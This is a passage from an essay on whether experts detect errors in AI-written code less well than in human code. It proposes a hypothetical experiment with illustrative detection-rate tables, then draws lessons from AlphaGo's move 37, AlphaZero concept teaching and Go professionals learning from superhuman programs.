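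Other experiments have also varied the stated author instead of the code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites two, one by Huang and colleagues with 37 students and one by Singh and colleagues with 385 developers. Such experiments can show how reviewers react to a supposed author, but not whether AI code is harder to read.

### Evidence for the two predictions

None of these experiments varies both who actually wrote the code, AI or human, and how expert the reader is. Some compare AI and human code without separating experts from novices, and others test only beginners. Su, Brasser and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Structure*, recruited both beginners and intermediate programmers for an eye-tracking experiment, but they varied how the code appeared on the screen, not who had written it. The data therefore don't show either of the predicted patterns.

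Borg and colleagues' result is some evidence against a strong form of the first prediction. Most of their participants were experienced and should have been much slower if AI assistance had badly disrupted the plans they relied on. They weren't, but most of what they read was the same human-written application.

The same result provides very little evidence about the second prediction. Borg and colleagues counted only solutions that passed their tests, so an error that the tests didn't cover would have gone unnoticed in either group. A developer who overlooked such an error might even have finished sooner.

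### An experiment that would decide

A direct test would give experts and novices the same unfamiliar programs, some written by human programmers and some by an AI model, and ask them to find an error in each. This design and the detection rates that follow are hypothetical.

The experts could be professionals with at least five years of experience in the language, and the novices could be students finishing a first course. The human-written and AI-written programs would solve the same tasks, be similar in length and pass the same tests before the researchers planted an error in each. Nothing would indicate whether a person or an AI wrote a program, because such labels affect how people read.

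Each program would also have a restructured version that does the same job but breaks familiar plans, for example by starting a counter at −1 and correcting for it later. The researchers could use the restructured human programs to measure how much of their advantage experts lose when the plans are definitely absent. They could then check whether the results for normal AI code are closer to those for normal human code or restructured human code.

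The planted errors would be either clashing or hidden. A clashing error contradicts a familiar plan in one visible place, such as a line that should add the new number to the total but adds the count instead. A hidden error leaves every line looking normal but makes the program fail in a special case, for example by dividing by zero when it averages an empty list. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) lists missed special cases among the three most common kinds of error in code by the model PanGu-Coder, so they are a realistic choice.

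The human-written and AI-written programs would contain the same kinds and numbers of errors, because otherwise a difference in detection could come from the errors instead of the code around them. It is unclear how much human and AI errors differ in practice. The *Survey* cites a study in which mistakes by the model Codex largely resembled those of human programmers, but *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) cites one by Tambon and colleagues that identified ten patterns unlike human errors.

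The first table shows what might happen if AI code breaks plans. The share of the expert advantage lost is always relative to the experts' 30-percentage-point lead on clashing errors in normal human code.

| Code | Clashing errors found (experts / novices) | Share lost | Hidden errors found (experts / novices) | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, normal | 80% / 50% | – | 42% / 39% | 0.9 |
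| Human, restructured | 57% / 45% | 0.6 | 51% / 39% | 0.6 |
| AI, normal | 60% / 45% | 0.5 | 50% / 38% | 0.6 |
| AI, restructured | 57% / 45% | 0.6 | 50% / 38% | 0.6 |

For clashing errors in normal AI code, experts lead by 60 − 45 = 15 points, so they lose half of their usual 30-point lead (1 − 15 ÷ 30 = 0.5). Restructuring the code makes little further difference because its plans were already broken.

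If AI code keeps the usual plans, the results for human code should be the same but those for AI code should change:

| Code | Clashing errors found (experts / novices) | Share lost | Hidden errors found (experts / novices) | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, normal | 80% / 50% | 0 | 42% / 39% | 0.9 |
| AI, restructured | 57% / 45% | 0.6 | 51% / 39% | 0.6 |

Experts now keep their full advantage over novices on clashing errors in normal AI code but lose 90% of it on hidden ones. Hidden errors are harder for everyone to find, but that alone doesn't explain the loss, because the ratio of the experts' detection rate to the novices' also falls, from 1.6 to about 1.1. Experts should also read normal AI code about as quickly as normal human code, or more slowly if the first prediction is right.

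In both tables, experts find more hidden errors when a program looks unusual. This assumes that unfamiliar code makes them stop and trace it with actual values. They may not, as the students who failed to complete the averaging program showed. If they don't, they should still find few hidden errors in the restructured versions. The clashing errors would still distinguish the two predictions.

The experiment would have to be much larger than most of those above. It would need roughly 310 experts and 310 novices to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall in the experts' lead from 30 to 15 points, if each person checked one program of each kind. If each person checked four of each kind, or 32 programs in all, it would need about 80 experts and 80 novices, provided that each person's answers were largely independent of one another.

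Planted errors also can't show how often AI models make hidden errors of their own. Experts might do equally well on matched errors in human and AI code but still miss more errors in AI code in practice, if a larger share of the errors AI models really make are hidden. The researchers could test this by adding programs with errors that human programmers and AI models made themselves, and comparing how many of each the experts found.

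## Go and chess moves by machines that experts misjudge

Go and chess programs have made moves that plainly break human convention. People can check how good those moves were because the best programs now play far better than any person and can estimate the value of a move that looks wrong to an expert. No comparable evaluator exists yet for AI-written code.

### Move 37

In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. They count lines inwards from the edge. A shoulder hit is a common move in which a player puts a stone diagonally next to an opposing stone, on the side nearer the centre, to stop it expanding that way. The opposing stone is usually on the third line, so the new stone goes on the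 fourth.

On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit on the fifth line. By the usual reasoning, this lets the opponent secure too wide a strip of territory along the edge. In the forum discussion *what was so great about move 37*, one viewer describes the live commentary as going from "misclick" to incomprehension, then to calling the move known to be bad, and finally to acceptance. A misclick was possible because a member of the DeepMind team was copying AlphaGo's moves onto the real board.

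The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016) calls AlphaGo's move 37 the apparent turning point and quotes the view that it "would never be played by a human player". Michael Redmond, a professional who commented on the match, said afterwards that AlphaGo had made some dangerous-looking moves work. Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's opponent, said he had never felt that he was leading. The commentators kept changing their minds about who was ahead, while AlphaGo's estimate of its chances of winning rose through the second half of the game.

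AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human player would choose move 37, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022). DeepMind trained this version on human games, so the figure is a rough measure of how far the move departed from convention. In the units used earlier for code, the move's surprise is log₂ 10,000, or about 13 bits.

Later analysis supports the move. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, a newer program, would have made one exchange of stones first and then played the same move. Like AlphaGo, KataGo learned by playing against itself, so both programs could misjudge the move in the same way, but people have had years to find a refutation.

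The commentators found most of the board familiar, saw at once that one stone was in an odd place, and were right that a human professional wouldn't have put it there. Their only mistake was concluding that the move was bad. This differs from a shuffled chessboard, where masters lose most of their advantage but have no reason to be confidently wrong.

Experts who agree that a move is bad may also all be relying on one person's opinion. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes an opening move that had become popular by the early 1990s and had a respectable win rate. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the greatest players of the 20th century, called it poor, and it soon disappeared from professional play.

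### When the strange move was a mistake

Move 37 is famous because it turned out well, but other strange moves in the same match did not. In the fourth game, Lee played a move that AlphaGo had given an extremely low probability. Later in the game, when AlphaGo estimated that it was behind, it made several odd moves that lost points, and Lee won. In the fifth game, according to the British Go Association, AlphaGo made a clear mistake in one corner, though Redmond thought it lost only about five points.

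Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) is more cautious about an early move in the fifth game, probably the same one, saying it looked like a mistake but could have been "a creative and effective new move". After move 37, observers had reason to doubt their judgement even when it was sound.

Experts can also overrate a move. Many people called Lee's winning move in the fourth game brilliant. Garlock (2016), in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, reports that Redmond went through the game carefully and became convinced that the move didn't work, although it had somehow prompted AlphaGo's fatal error. None of these accounts counts how often commentators objected to AlphaGo's moves and how often they were right, so they can't show what proportion of such objections are wrong.

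### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess entirely by playing against itself, yet its play is still partly humanlike. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and patterns inside the program. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for the ideas that human players lack and tested whether grandmasters could learn them.

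They began with positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. In each position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero chose with worse ones that it had considered. AlphaZero's neural network turns every board into a long list of numbers, *z*. Schut and colleagues searched for a list of weights, *v*, mostly zeros, for which the weighted sum was at least as high on the chosen line (+) as on a worse line (−) at every step *t*:

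*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻

Such a *v*, which they called a concept, represents something that the chosen line has more of. If AlphaZero's choice in another position satisfies the same inequalities, that position is an example of the concept and can serve as a puzzle.

Most of these candidates were useless, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. They first tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in the relevant positions, training it on some examples and testing it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only the concepts that they could reconstruct more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates.

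Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They solved these puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
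| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| **All four** | **13 of 52 (25%)** | **24 of 51 (47%)** |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square that helps control the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, where it provoked a Black pawn to advance to h6, then retreated it to e3. The resulting positions differ only in that pawn. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. This trade normally loses the game, and it works here only because the pawn's advance has weakened Black's king. Like the starting value of −1 in the averaging program, the odd move makes sense only because of something that happens much later. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept at first, and two of four afterwards.

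The improvement is encouraging but uncertain. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. With eight rises and two falls adding up to 11 extra puzzles, the standard error across the 13 concepts should be at least 0.3. The gain could still be statistically significant, but a simpler test that counts only rises and falls gives a borderline result. If rises and falls were equally likely, eight or more of the ten changes would be rises about 5.5% of the time.

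The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who tried the second set of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions to the first. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept and acknowledge that the solutions may simply have prompted the players to look for counterintuitive moves. They think this is less likely with top players, who look for such moves all the time. But these players had missed three-quarters of the answers at first, so learning to distrust the natural move in general could have helped them too. The study therefore suggests that experts can get better at finding a machine's moves after seeing a dozen or so examples, but not that they learned the particular concepts.

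### Professional Go before and after strong programs

Go records allow a much larger test of whether experts learn from machines. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made in the first 60 moves of games from 1950 to 2021. They had KataGo choose its own move in each position and estimate the chance of winning after its move and after the professional's. A move's quality was 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move gave a 52% chance of winning and the professional's gave 49%, the score was 97.

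Each game's novelty score was 60 minus the number of the first move that made its sequence of moves different from that of every earlier game in the data. A game that first differed on move 10 scored 50.

Quality changed little from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply. Novelty also rose sharply, although it should tend to fall over time as players use up the possible openings. The table shows how the quality of the novel moves changed compared with other moves. Each figure is the difference in points from the average for other moves before strong programs appeared, adjusted for the player and the stage of the game.

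| Type of move | Before strong programs | After |
|---|---|---|
| First novel move of a game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| Other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Before 2016, a professional who left a known sequence lost about 0.6 points, so convention was a good guide. Afterwards, the loss was only about 0.1 points.

The title claims more than this result supports. Each game has only one first novel move, which is about one in 60 of the moves studied. The extra half-point these moves gained therefore adds less than 0.01 points to the average, while moves of all kinds improved by about 0.6. A new move might lead to better play later in the game, but Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

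The researchers tested whether players had merely memorised the machines' moves. Quality also rose among the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. It rose after move 20, by which point 99% of games had reached a sequence never seen before, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line. Memorised openings can't explain all of this. But players might still have memorised local patterns, which chess memory research calls chunks, and used them in whole-board positions that were new. One such pattern would be a better way to answer an attack on a corner.

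Access to the programs seems to have helped players improve. *Computers and chess masters* (2024) describes a natural experiment in which Korean professionals doing military service had no access to the new software. They showed no significant improvement, while their peers with access did. Military service may have held them back in other ways, but the comparison is still better evidence of the software's effect than a rise in the average. The same review cites Choi and colleagues, who found that the gain levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years and was considerably larger for younger players.

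Beheim examined 118,348 games between human players from 1600 to 2024, looking mostly at the first two moves. The mix of openings shifted abruptly in 2018, but the pace of change soon returned to its level before AlphaGo, and no new families of openings appeared. Two moves are too few to capture most of what Shin and colleagues measured. Still, the comparison suggests that professionals learned new continuations within openings they already knew and did not have to replace their whole understanding of the game.

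### Why experts can learn unfamiliar play but not random boards

A strong program makes an odd move for a reason that also applies in other positions, so the pattern recurs. A player who has seen it several times can store it as a chunk or adjust when a familiar plan seems right. Schut and colleagues' first filter tested this kind of regularity directly. The earlier version of AlphaZero learned more about a concept from examples of it than from random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it could apply what it learned to new examples.

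Random boards have no such regularity. A player who studied a thousand independently shuffled boards could practise ways of memorising them, but would learn nothing about the next board except how often pieces land together by chance. Experts' disadvantage on unfamiliar but orderly material should therefore shrink with exposure, while the loss of their advantage on scrambled material should be nearly permanent.

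The evidence from Go and chess fits this but doesn't test all of it. None of these studies compared experts with novices, so they show that experts improved but not whether they regained a lead over novices. No study gave similar players equal practice on machine moves and on random boards.

### What a code reviewer lacks

A Go player who doubts a move can run an engine and within seconds get a score and the moves that should follow. The score measures the chance of winning, which is all that matters in the game. A programmer can run odd-looking code to check that its output is right, but only for the inputs someone thinks to try. Tests can't show whether the next person to change the code will misunderstand it.

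The commentators in 2016 were also judging a player stronger than themselves, so an odd move had a fair chance of being a good one. Reviewers of AI-written code can't assume the same about its oddities. Some, such as unused parameters and redundant variables, serve no purpose, and a reviewer would be wrong to learn to trust them. Song and colleagues found that a model's answers to the same request vary from run to run, which suggests that the useful patterns in AI-written code may recur less reliably than those in a Go engine's play.

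Code reviewers also get lopsided feedback. They may find out that they approved a faulty change when the program fails, perhaps months later, but they will probably never find out that they rejected a sound but unusual one, because nobody runs the rejected version. Reading more AI-written changes would then not correct false alarms like the one over move 37.
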